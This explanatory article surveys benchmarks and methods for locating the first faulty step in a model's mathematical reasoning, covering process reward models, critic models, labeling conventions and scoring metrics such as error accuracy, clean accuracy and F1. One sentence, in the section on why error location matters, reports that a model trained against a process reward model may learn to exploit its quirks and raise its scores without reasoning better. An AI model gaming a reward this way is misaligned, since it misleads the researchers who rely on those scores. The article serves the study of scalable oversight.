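# Benchmarks for finding the first faulty step in a model's reasoning

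## Step-by-step solutions and the models that check them

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer, and some of that reasoning is wrong. A few benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing models, measure how well a second model can find where the reasoning goes wrong. Each case contains a problem and a complete solution, or trace, divided into numbered steps. The trace is all the written reasoning that leads to an answer or a proof, and a step is one unit of it, usually a paragraph. The model being tested typically has to name the first step that contains an error, or report that every step is correct. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator, and any model that judges it is called a checker.

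*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave step-by-step working its usual name, chain of thought, and showed a simple way to get it from a model. When a few worked examples were placed before the question, large models copied their format. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example showed only the answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

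The written steps also give a reader something to inspect, although Wei and colleagues cautioned that they may not reveal everything the model computes. They read 50 solutions in which one model had reached the right answer to a grade-school problem, and the reasoning was sound in 48 of them. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct apart from a small slip, such as an arithmetic error or one missing step. A right answer was therefore good evidence of sound reasoning on easy problems, but ProcessBench later found that it is much weaker evidence on olympiad problems.

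### Rewarding the answer or rewarding the steps

Researchers improve a model's reasoning partly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and is easy to compute, because a program can compare the answer with a stored key. A process reward depends on each step. Steps have no stored key, so someone has to judge them or find a substitute for that judgment.

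*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compares feedback on reasoning steps (process-based) with feedback on final answers (outcome-based) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The two led to similar final-answer error rates. When a reward model picked the best of many samples, the rate was 16.6% for models that learned from final answers and 14.8% for models that learned from human-written solutions. The methods differed more in trace error, the share of solutions with a right answer that contain at least one wrong step. Trace error was 12.4% at best for reinforcement learning on final answers alone, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. These figures are rough, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both human raters must object to a step and 22.8% if one objection is enough.

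Uesato and colleagues already had people find the first faulty step to produce training data. They asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one, and labelled every step before the mark as correct and every step from the mark onward as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 annotated solutions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human feedback and the harder MATH dataset. This time, feedback on steps gave clearly better results. Their two main reward models had learned from different data, so the kind of feedback might not have been the only cause of the difference. They therefore also trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, varying only the kind of feedback. Feedback on steps again gave better results, at every amount of data.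 The harder problems may explain the change from 2022. GSM8K solutions are short, which leaves less room for faulty working to end in a correct answer.

### How a process reward model works

Lightman and colleagues favored a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score each step of a solution for correctness. Theirs was a language model that predicted one extra token (a word or piece of a word) at the end of each step to indicate whether the step was correct. The step's score is the probability the model gave to "correct". During training, a step with label y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and score r adds a penalty of −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. For a faulty step, a score of 0.30 adds a penalty of 0.36 and a score of 0.90 adds 2.30, so training pushes the scores of faulty steps down.

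If a PRM scores the steps of a four-step solution 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.5, the third step is the predicted first error because it is the first to score below the threshold. Ranking whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives about 0.17 here; other researchers take the lowest score, 0.30.

PRMs were first used to rank solutions. In Best-of-N, a generator produces N solutions to a problem and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With a large N, the PRM of Lightman and colleagues raised the generator's success rate to 78.2% on 500 test problems, and its lead over majority voting and an outcome reward model grew with N. However, Best-of-N tests a checker only indirectly, because a chosen solution with the right answer counts as a success even if the PRM missed errors in its steps. Zheng,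 Zhang and colleagues (2024) added in *ProcessBench* that the result depends heavily on which generator supplies the solutions. Asking a checker to identify the faulty step avoids both problems.

The quality of a PRM is limited by the quality of its step labels, which come from two main sources, the first being people. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that makes no useful progress. Because human labeling is expensive, the researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have misrated at least one step in each. In their small-scale experiments, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. They trained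 only on labels up to the first incorrect step.

The other source is automatic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which the right answer is still within reach, and estimated this by sampling, a technique that goes by the name Monte Carlo. The procedure is as follows:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Let a model (the "completer") write N separate continuations from that point.
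3. Compare the N final answers with the key.

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 do, the step gets 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does, so the same step gets 1. If the next step contains an error and only 1 of 8 continuations recovers from it, the soft label falls to 0.125 while the hard label stays at 1. Wang and colleagues trained their own PRM on hard labels with N = 8, because an ordinary language model can handle two fixed labels without any change to its design.

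*Math-Shepherd*'s procedure needs an answer key and computing time but no annotators. It samples continuations from every step, whereas *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced a binary search for the first error, which takes less computing time. The search starts by sampling continuations from the middle step of a solution known to be wrong. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the error is assumed to be in the second half; otherwise, it is assumed to be in the first. The search then repeats within that half. For a solution of 16 steps, this takes four rounds of sampling instead of about sixteen.

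Both versions measure a step's chance of leading to a correct answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name PRM for a model that judges the current step and calls a model that predicts eventual success a value model. A completer can recover from a wrong step or make an error after a right one, and this noise matters on ProcessBench.

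### Critics

The other main kind of checker is a critic, a general language model that is given the problem, the numbered steps and an instruction to find errors. It writes out its assessment, then gives the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if it finds none. A critic needs no special training, though Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, that some researchers do train models for the job. Critics are also called generative verifiers or generative PRMs.

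A PRM scores a whole solution in one pass but returns only numbers. A critic is slower and costs more, but it gives reasons for its objections, which a person can read and reject. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, point out two further advantages of critics: users can spell out the grading standard in the instructions and spend more computing time on the check. Critics also improve whenever general models do, while a PRM stays the same until someone retrains it.

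### Why the place of an error matters

It is useful for a checker to locate a mistake, as well as judge a solution right or wrong, for several reasons, the most obvious being that the location helps with repair. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models of that time could often correct a solution once they were given the location of the first mistake, even though they were poor at finding it. Newer reasoning models show some ability to find such mistakes, according to *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). Knowing the location saves even more work in a long proof. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, observe that once an error is located, one can revise the part that contains it and leave the rest alone.

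Locating the error helps training for a related reason. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, an outcome reward marks down all ten steps, including the six good ones. A reward based on the error's location can spare those six. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that PRMs improve it. The same paper warns that a model trained directly against a PRM may learn to exploit the PRM's quirks, which raises its scores without improving its reasoning.

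Checking solutions also takes time. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of human labor to annotate 200 solutions, or roughly two and a half hours each, including reviews. A correct pointer to the first faulty step would save much of that time, but a false alarm sends someone to study a sound step. The organizers of First Proof, a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems, have begun to account for reading time in their scoring. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the October 2026 batch, in which a wrong proof could score below zero while a blank submission scored zero on correctness.

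Researchers usually also give a larger motive, scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers hope that a person who could never assess a forty-page proof might still assess a specific objection to one line of it. Bowman and colleagues found some early support for the general idea. On tasks chosen to be hard for both people and the AI assistant, people who could chat with the unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) builds on a similar intuition, that a weak supervisor can criticize an answer more easily than judge it outright.

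Zheng and colleagues present ProcessBench as groundwork for scalable oversight. The link is plausible but still mostly a hope. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists PRMs among the main methods of scalable oversight and notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and code, where individual steps can often be verified. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The benchmarks are also limited to work that people can still check, given enough time, because someone has to know where the errors are.

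### The benchmarks at a glance

*FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on checking proofs, traces the explicit form of the task to BIG-Bench Mistake, which Tyen and colleagues built from puzzles such as sorting words. Most later sets use mathematics, and they differ mainly in where their errors come from. Some contain natural errors, which a model made while solving a problem. Others contain planted errors, which somebody deliberately wrote into a correct solution, as Song, Su and colleagues did with GPT-4o's help in *PRMBENCH* (2025). One of the newest sets does not fit neatly into either category, because it collects mistakes that human mathematicians made in their own papers.

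The sets also differ in what a checker must find. In ProcessBench, it must find only the first faulty step, which is also one of the three tasks in Hard2Verify. In DeltaBench, introduced by He, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, it must find every faulty section of a long trace, where a section is a group of steps that serve one sub-task. The two sets from 2026 have no numbered steps, so a checker must list the errors and where they occur.

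| Benchmark | Makers | Date | Source of the errors | Who labeled them | Cases | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake | Tyen and colleagues | Nov 2023 | Natural (PaLM 2) | People without special expertise; mostly a program for one of five tasks | 2,186 | 5.0 to 24.5 steps on average, by task |
| ProcessBench | Zheng and colleagues | Dec 2024 | Natural (12 open models) | Experts with doctoral-level mathematics | 3,400 | 7.1 steps on average |
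| PRMBench | Song and colleagues | Jan 2025 | Planted (GPT-4o) | GPT-4o, with human checks on 10% | 6,216 | 13.4 steps on average |
| DeltaBench | He and colleagues | Feb 2025 | Natural (reasoning models) | Master's and PhD graduates | 1,236 | 4,418 tokens in 16 sections on average |
| Hard2Verify | Pandit and colleagues | Oct 2025 | Natural (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4) | Mathematics experts, most with advanced graduate training | 200 | 9.3 steps on average |
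| ArxivMathGradingBench | Barkallah and colleagues | May 2026 | Human mathematicians' own errors | The papers' authors, in revision notes | 100 papers, 109 errors | Whole papers |
| FirstProofGradingBench | Barkallah and colleagues | May 2026 | Natural (AI proofs of research problems) | Expert referees; GPT-5.5 merged their reports | 16 proofs, 24 errors | Whole proofs |

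## What counts as the first faulty step, and how answers are scored

A test case consists of a problem and a solution divided into n steps, s0 to s(n−1). The checker returns the index of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct. Because the count starts at zero, "step 2" is the third step. Zheng and colleagues defined the task this way for ProcessBench, and Pandit and colleagues kept the definition for the matching task in Hard2Verify.

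Scoring depends only on the step number. A checker gets no credit for naming a step next to the faulty one, but it gets full credit for naming the right step even if its reason is wrong.

### A worked example

One problem in ProcessBench is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a solution that runs roughly as follows:

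- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to n = 28, but the right answer is 152. The experts labeled step 2 as the first faulty step because its formula is false. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The missing minus sign turns cos 208°, about −0.88, into cos 28°, about +0.88.

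The error is easy to miss because the words just before the formula are true. The graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that means cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152°. To catch the error, a checker has to work out what the symmetry implies or try a number in the formula. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues used as a critic, tried θ = 30°, found that cos 30° is √3/2 while cos 150° is −√3/2, and answered 2.

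The checker must also avoid blaming step 3, because cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true and the −28° comes from an earlier error. Testing 28 against the original problem would show that the solution contains an error, but not which step it is in.

### Labeling the steps after an error

Labeling in ProcessBench stops at the first error because it can be unclear whether later steps count as correct. Step 3 of the cosine solution illustrates the problem, and Zheng and colleagues give a simpler case. If a step concludes that x = 2 when x should be 3, the next steps may be algebraically valid but still use the wrong value. Experts could disagree about whether those steps are correct, because "correct" could mean "valid given what came before" or "true".

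A benchmark that labels every step needs a rule for steps that follow from an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues chose a strict one for Hard2Verify, where any step that derives from a mistake is itself incorrect. Their guidelines forbid "error carried forward", the school practice of taking off marks once for a mistake and then accepting later work that is consistent with it. In their example, a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. They modeled the rule on mathematics competitions, where only a wholly correct solution earns full marks.

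Long traces from reasoning models pose a different problem, because the model may make an error, abandon that line of reasoning and continue soundly. For DeltaBench, He and colleagues therefore had annotators judge every section of a trace. For each faulty section, the annotators also recorded the step where the error first occurs, an explanation and a correction. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed two rules for labeling single steps in such traces. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect ("Error Propagation"), and a step that repairs the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct ("Error Cessation").

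Suppose a model works out (12 + 5) × 2 − 4 in four steps. The conventions lead to these labels:

| Step | Working | ProcessBench | Uesato and colleagues | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 + 5 = 17 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 1 | 17 × 2 = 36 | First error | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 2 | 36 − 4 = 32 | No label | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 3 | No, 17 × 2 = 34, so the answer is 34 − 4 = 30 | No label | Incorrect | Correct |

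The rules of Yang and colleagues give the same labels as the Hard2Verify column. All of the conventions put the first error at step 1, so the choice between them mainly matters when a benchmark scores every step. For example, a checker that accepts 36 − 4 = 32 as sound arithmetic loses credit on Hard2Verify. The instructions to critics state the strict rule, but a PRM can't be given instructions, so it applies whatever convention its training labels followed.

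### Omissions and unproved claims

Zheng and colleagues list four typical kinds of error for their annotators: mathematical (such as a wrong calculation), logical (such as an invalid deduction), conceptual (such as a misunderstanding of the problem), and completeness (such as a missing condition or justification). They add that the list is not exhaustive and that annotators should rely on their own expertise. A missing condition is awkward to assign to a numbered step because the error is something the solution leaves out.

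By Pandit and colleagues' convention, if a proof as a whole misses a case, annotators mark its last step, where the proof is declared complete. If an intermediate result misses a case, they mark the step that states the result and every step that depends on it. The guidelines illustrate this with a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately but proves the positive part only for whole numbers. The error is in the step that concludes the positive case. The example also omits zero, presumably by accident, so by the rule for whole proofs the last step is wrong too. A sensible reader might object to the missing zero much earlier, at the step that introduces the split. If that were the only error, the objection would score nothing despite being right in substance.

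In Hard2Verify, a step that makes a true claim is still incorrect if the claim doesn't follow from the problem and earlier correct steps. When a step cites a theorem, annotators check that the theorem's conditions hold and that the solution applies it properly. They are more lenient about phrases such as "Case 2 follows by a similar argument", which they accept if they can confirm that the argument carries over. In ProcessBench, a missing justification is an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The same missing justification could therefore pass in one benchmark and fail in the other, so a checker's score depends partly on how closely its standard of rigor matches the annotators'.

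### Where one step ends

Models usually separate steps with blank lines, but Zheng and colleagues found these breaks too irregular to rely on. Some solutions were split into many short, incomplete pieces, while others packed several ideas into one paragraph. The researchers removed all line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to add new paragraph breaks without changing the text. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped every solution whose final answer changed.

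Other researchers divide solutions into steps differently. He and colleagues split traces at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, while Pandit and colleagues told the models generating the solutions to mark their own steps. *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing reasoning errors, uses single sentences, and 1,171 of 2,030 contained something verifiable. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, object that splitting by an outside rule imposes boundaries the model did not choose and may leave segments incomplete. In their training method, the model marks the end of each thought as it writes.

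How a solution is split into steps matters because the expected answer is a step number. If a paragraph break fell just after the words "cosine is symmetric about 180°" in the cosine solution, step 2 would be true and the error would move to step 3. A checker that understood the mistake but attached it to the sentence about symmetry would then fail. Larger steps reduce this risk and make the task easier because there are fewer to choose from, but a correct answer then locates the error less precisely.

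### Mistakes that the solution corrects

In the arithmetic example above, the model notices its slip and reaches the right answer, 30, but step 1 is still the first error under a literal reading of the ProcessBench task. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) applies the same principle to training labels. A judging model reads the step and everything that follows, and must label the step incorrect if later reasoning repaired a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. A correction of something unrelated does not count against the step. According to *When the Chain Breaks*, DeltaBench omits errors that a trace may have corrected later, while the annotators for *When the Chain Breaks*'s own data marked them.

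Yang and colleagues tested how existing PRMs treat such solutions. They built two sets in which every final answer was right. In one set all the steps were correct, and in the other the solutions made mistakes and then corrected them. Three PRMs judged whether the solutions were correct:

| PRM | Accuracy on flawless solutions | Accuracy on self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
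| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that PRMs become less effective when a model revises its own solution. That follows if a solution counts as correct whenever its final answer is right, as the test appears to assume. But on a benchmark for finding the first error, a PRM that flagged the mistaken step would be correct, even if the model later fixed the mistake.

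It can also be unclear whether a correction has taken place. Yang and colleagues use a geometry solution to illustrate how they divide text into steps. A chord AB cuts off an arc of 120°, and C is a point on that arc. The model states that the angle ACB is 60°, then writes that it need not be 60°, then concludes that it is 60° after all. The true value is 120°, because C lies on the 120° arc. Under a strict rule, the first error is the first mention of 60°. Under a rule that forgives withdrawn claims, the answer depends on whether the model's second statement counts as a withdrawal. If it does, the first error is the later return to 60°.

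### Errors that surface late

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the origin of an error from its exposure, the place where it becomes visible. One example is a medical question about what damages the islet cells of the pancreas in a ten-year-old boy with recent diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 make plausible points about genetic susceptibility and immune cells. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong, since furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV, a method that checks a solution block by block from the start, picked step 5 as the first faulty step, but the error originated in step 2.

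The errors in this test set are planted, so the label marks the step where the researchers' procedure put the error. The slip about furosemide does not seem to follow from an early claim about causes, so the solution may contain two unrelated errors. Step 2 would be the right answer either way, because the task is to find the earliest error.

To make the distinction precise, Wang and colleagues give every step two yes-or-no values. The incoming value is 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support the step. The outgoing value is 1 if the step is a valid basis for the one after it. A checker that only looks backward stops at the first step with an incoming value of 0. Wang and colleagues also count steps with an incoming value of 1 and an outgoing value of 0, and they prove two theorems about the earliest suspicious position:

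- Using both values never finds it later than using the incoming value alone, and sometimes finds it earlier. The reason is that the earliest item in a larger set cannot come later than the earliest item in a smaller set within it.
- No rule based on incoming values alone can always find it, because two solutions can have identical incoming values and different outgoing ones.

The theorems provide limited support for looking ahead. In the example that proves the first, every step has an incoming value of 1, meaning that it follows from what came before. The solution is therefore flawless, and the outgoing value raises a false alarm. This can happen whenever a step uses an older result instead of the step just before it. The practical reason to look ahead is that real checkers mistake plausible steps for supported ones, and later trouble can prompt them to go back and recheck. A critic can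 do this because it reads the whole solution, whereas a standard PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point.

PRO, the method Wang and colleagues propose, picks suspect steps, rewrites each one and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. Using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it identified the right step in 40.0% of the flawed medical solutions, against 27.6% for GoV, but it passed fewer of the flawless ones (71.1% against 81.8%). On an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, PRO scored slightly below GoV at depth 2 (98.4% against 99.4%) and well above it at depth 8 (56.5% against 46.6%). This fits the idea that longer chains leave more room between where an error occurs and where it shows, although the experiment varied only the depth, not that distance.

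### Error accuracy, clean accuracy and F1

Two numbers describe how well a checker performs the task:

- Error accuracy, E, is the share of flawed solutions for which the checker names exactly the first faulty step.
- Clean accuracy, C, is the share of flawless solutions for which it returns −1.

Localization F1 is the harmonic mean of error accuracy (E) and clean accuracy (C), 2EC/(E + C). The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is. A checker that always returned −1 would have a clean accuracy of 100% and an error accuracy of 0%, so the ordinary average would be 50% but the F1 would be 0.

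Pandit and colleagues report both kinds of average for Hard2Verify, as Balanced Accuracy and Balanced F1, and E and C can be calculated from the two. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has a Balanced Accuracy of 49.44 and a Balanced F1 of 2.50 on the localization task. The sum of E and C is therefore 2 × 49.44 = 98.88, and their product is 2.50 × 98.88 / 2 = 123.6. The two numbers with that sum and product are about 97.6 and 1.3. The averages don't determine which is which, but the full results list 97.62 for clean accuracy and 1.27 for error accuracy. Those percentages match 41 of 42 flawless solutions and 2 of 158 flawed ones. The model passed nearly every solution, which the Balanced Accuracy of 49.44 does not show on its own.

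A checker can have a low F1 because it misses errors or because it flags correct solutions, and the score doesn't show which. On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an F1 of 10.9 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct has 14.3. The Llama model found the faulty step in 44.4% of flawed solutions but passed only 6.2% of flawless ones. The Qwen model passed every flawless solution but found only 7.7% of the errors. Anyone choosing a checker needs both accuracies, because the Llama model would raise many false alarms and the Qwen model would rarely flag anything.

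DeltaBench's F1 measures something different from ProcessBench's F1, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable. It combines precision, the share of flagged sections that are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty sections that the checker flags. He and colleagues calculate it for each trace and average the results, so a checker that finds two of three faulty sections earns partial credit.

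### What a guess would score

Pandit and colleagues put the score of random guessing at 50, assuming that a guesser is right half the time on flawless solutions and half the time on flawed ones. That is reasonable for their other two tasks, which require a yes or no about each step or about the whole solution. It is too high for localization, where the guesser also has to pick the right step.

On nine-step solutions, close to the Hard2Verify average of 9.3 steps, random guessing gives an F1 of 10%. Suppose a guesser flips a coin to decide whether a solution has an error and, if it decides yes, names a step at random. It passes half of the flawless solutions, so C = 1/2. It finds the first faulty step in a flawed solution with probability 1/2 × 1/9, so E = 1/18. The F1 is 2 × (1/2) × (1/18) / (1/2 + 1/18) = 1/10. For n steps, it is 1/(n + 1), or about 12% for ProcessBench, where solutions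 average between seven and eight steps.

A better guessing strategy scores slightly higher. The best F1 that blind guessing can reach on solutions with n steps is 2/(√n + 1)². For nine steps this is 12.5%, reached by reporting an error three times out of four. Knowing where errors tend to occur helps more, and in ProcessBench a large share occur in the early steps. If a quarter of all errors fell in one particular step, a guesser who flipped a coin to decide whether to report an error, and always named that step, would reach 20%. Flipping a separate coin for every step is far worse, because a flawless nine-step solution would be judged correct only once in 512 tries, and the F1 would be under 0.4%.

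The lower baseline changes how to interpret some results. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, with an F1 of 37.28, scored more than three times as high as the coin-flipping guesser, although Pandit and colleagues describe it as significantly below random guessing. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at 2.50, and Skywork-PRM-7B, at 8.36, did score below the guesser. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the checkers.

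### From PRM scores to verdicts

Testing a PRM requires choosing a threshold below which a step counts as faulty, and this choice can change the result. In the earlier example, the four steps scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60. If the third step, s2, is the first error, any threshold from just above 0.30 up to 0.95 gives the right answer. A threshold of 0.20 flags nothing, so the PRM misses the error. A threshold of 0.97 flags s1 first, so the PRM fails because of a false alarm before the real error.

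Raising the threshold therefore lowers clean accuracy or leaves it unchanged, while error accuracy rises and then falls. *FreePRM* (2025) reports this pattern on ProcessBench, with the best F1 at a threshold of 0.9 and a sharp drop above it. False alarms also add up over a solution. If a PRM wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently from step to step, it passes only 63% of flawless nine-step solutions.

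There is no standard way to choose the threshold:

- *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) fixes it at 0.5.
- For the PRMs that need a threshold, Zheng and colleagues use the value with the highest F1 on the grade-school subset of ProcessBench, then apply it to the harder subsets.
- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does the same with the MATH subset.
- *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also chooses the way of scoring a step separately for each model. One option is to judge a step by how much the score changes from the end of the previous step, and not by its level.
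- *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), which uses a related benchmark called VisualProcessBench, picks one threshold per model for the best F1 on validation data. Its own PRM first lowers the score of any step that it is unsure about.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold can matter by giving two PRMs the best possible threshold on each subset. Skywork-PRM-7B's score rose only from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH, but from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench. Most of the gain on OlympiadBench came from clean accuracy, which rose from 31.9% to 48.1%, because the threshold set on grade-school problems had made the PRM flag errors in far too many correct olympiad solutions. Even with the best threshold, its error accuracy was only 18.9%, so poor tuning does not explain the weak result.

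He and colleagues doubted that a threshold from short solutions would suit the long traces in DeltaBench, so they set each PRM's threshold one standard deviation below its mean score on the dataset. This adapts to each PRM's scale, but it largely fixes how many sections the PRM will flag. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of sections would fall below the threshold, however many errors the traces contained. The rule also requires scores for a whole dataset, so it can't be applied to a single solution on its own.

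For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the benchmark's 200 solutions to choose a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 for each PRM, and noted that the choice could change performance considerably. They appear to have scored the PRMs on only the other 100. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's clean accuracy of 55.56% matches 10 of 18 flawless solutions, and its error accuracy of 28.05% matches 23 of 82 flawed ones, for a total of 100. If they did, a single flawless solution moves clean accuracy by more than five points, and the PRMs and critics were not scored on the same set of solutions.

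Critics have no threshold, but the wording of the prompt can change their results just as much. Pandit and colleagues asked critics either to name the first faulty step or to judge every step, with the first "no" taken as the answer. Asking about every step raised the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.46 to 62.78 but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.18 to 33.55.

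## Finding a mistake and fixing it: BIG-Bench Mistake

By 2023, researchers had noticed that language models often made their answers worse when they tried to correct their own reasoning. Tyen and colleagues split self-correction into two abilities, finding the mistake and correcting the output, and tested each separately using a dataset they built, BIG-Bench Mistake.

### The dataset

PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, wrote the 2,186 solutions. They cover five tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests for language models. The tasks are sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and Dyck languages, where the model must close a sequence of open brackets. Tyen and colleagues picked tasks that PaLM 2 did badly on, and where mistakes are unambiguous and can be spotted without expertise.

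Dyck languages has 986 solutions, of which 504 end in a wrong answer. The other four tasks have 300 solutions each, 255 (85%) with a wrong answer and 45 with a right one. Because annotation is expensive, the researchers chose mostly wrong answers to find as many mistakes as possible, but they kept some right answers because faulty steps can still lead to one. At least three annotators read each of these 1,200 solutions and stopped at the first wrong step, and the majority's choice became the label. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was between 0.979 and 0.998 on every task. For Dyck languages, a program checked most steps against the expected ones.

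One solution sorts the words *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity*:

- Thought 1: The first letters are h, p, p and c.
- Thought 2: So *credulity* comes before *hypochlorite*, and both come before *ponderosa* and *phone*, whose order is still open.
- Thought 3: The second letters of *ponderosa* and *phone* are o and h.
- Thought 4: So *phone* comes before *ponderosa*, and the order is *credulity*, *phone*, *ponderosa*.
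- Thought 5: The answer is *credulity*, *hypochlorite*, *phone*, *ponderosa*.

The first faulty step is Thought 4, which leaves out *hypochlorite*. The word reappears in Thought 5 without explanation, and the final answer is correct.

In the logical deduction task, 294 of the 300 solutions contain a mistake, including at least 39 of the 45 with right answers. In the arithmetic task, 255 solutions have wrong answers, but the annotators found a mistake in only 238 solutions, so at least 17 wrong answers have no labeled cause. Either the annotators missed an error or the program that compared answers rejected a right one because of its format.

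### Three ways to ask for the mistake

Tyen and colleagues tested five models with three kinds of prompt, each with three worked examples. A model could read the whole solution and name the first faulty step, give a yes or no for every step, or write out a check of every step before each verdict. In the two step-by-step methods, the model saw the solution only up to the step in question, and its first "no" counted as its answer. GPT-4 did best overall, with these results in percent:

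| Method | Accuracy | Clean accuracy | Error accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for the whole solution | 39.80 | 84.5 | 35.2 | 49.6 |
| Yes or no for each step | 52.87 | 78.0 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Written check of each step | 43.40 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 39.8 |

The first three columns are averages over the five tasks, and F1 combines the averages for clean and error accuracy. Because most solutions in the set are flawed, plain accuracy mainly reflects error accuracy. Written checks rank second on plain accuracy but last on F1, because GPT-4 raised so many false alarms. The clean accuracies are rough, since logical deduction has only six flawless solutions. GPT-4 passed all six with either of the shorter methods and none with written checks. Without that task, average clean accuracy still falls steeply, from 80.6% to 72.5% to 45.0%.

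Tyen and colleagues suggest that the amount of output is responsible, since each extra call to the model is another chance of a false alarm. Extra calls could explain the small drop between the first two methods, but not the much larger drop between the two step-by-step methods, which both make one call per step. Writing out a check must also have made GPT-4 more likely to object to any given step. In the Dyck task, where solutions average 24.5 steps, GPT-4's clean accuracy fell from 78.6% to 13.8%. If the flawless solutions are of average length and false alarms are independent, GPT-4 wrongly rejected about 1% of steps with a plain yes or no and about 8% with a written check.

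Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, also tested whether finding a mistake is a good way to predict a wrong final answer. Calling every answer wrong scores 78 on the paper's measure, because 85% of the answers are wrong. GPT-4 scored between 81 and 85 on word sorting. Tyen calls mistake finding a poor strategy for judging answers.

### Repair by backtracking

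To test correction on its own, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of its mistakes. The procedure, called backtracking, works as follows:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose the likeliest next word each time.
2. The researchers look up the first faulty step in the labels. If the solution has none, it stays as it is.
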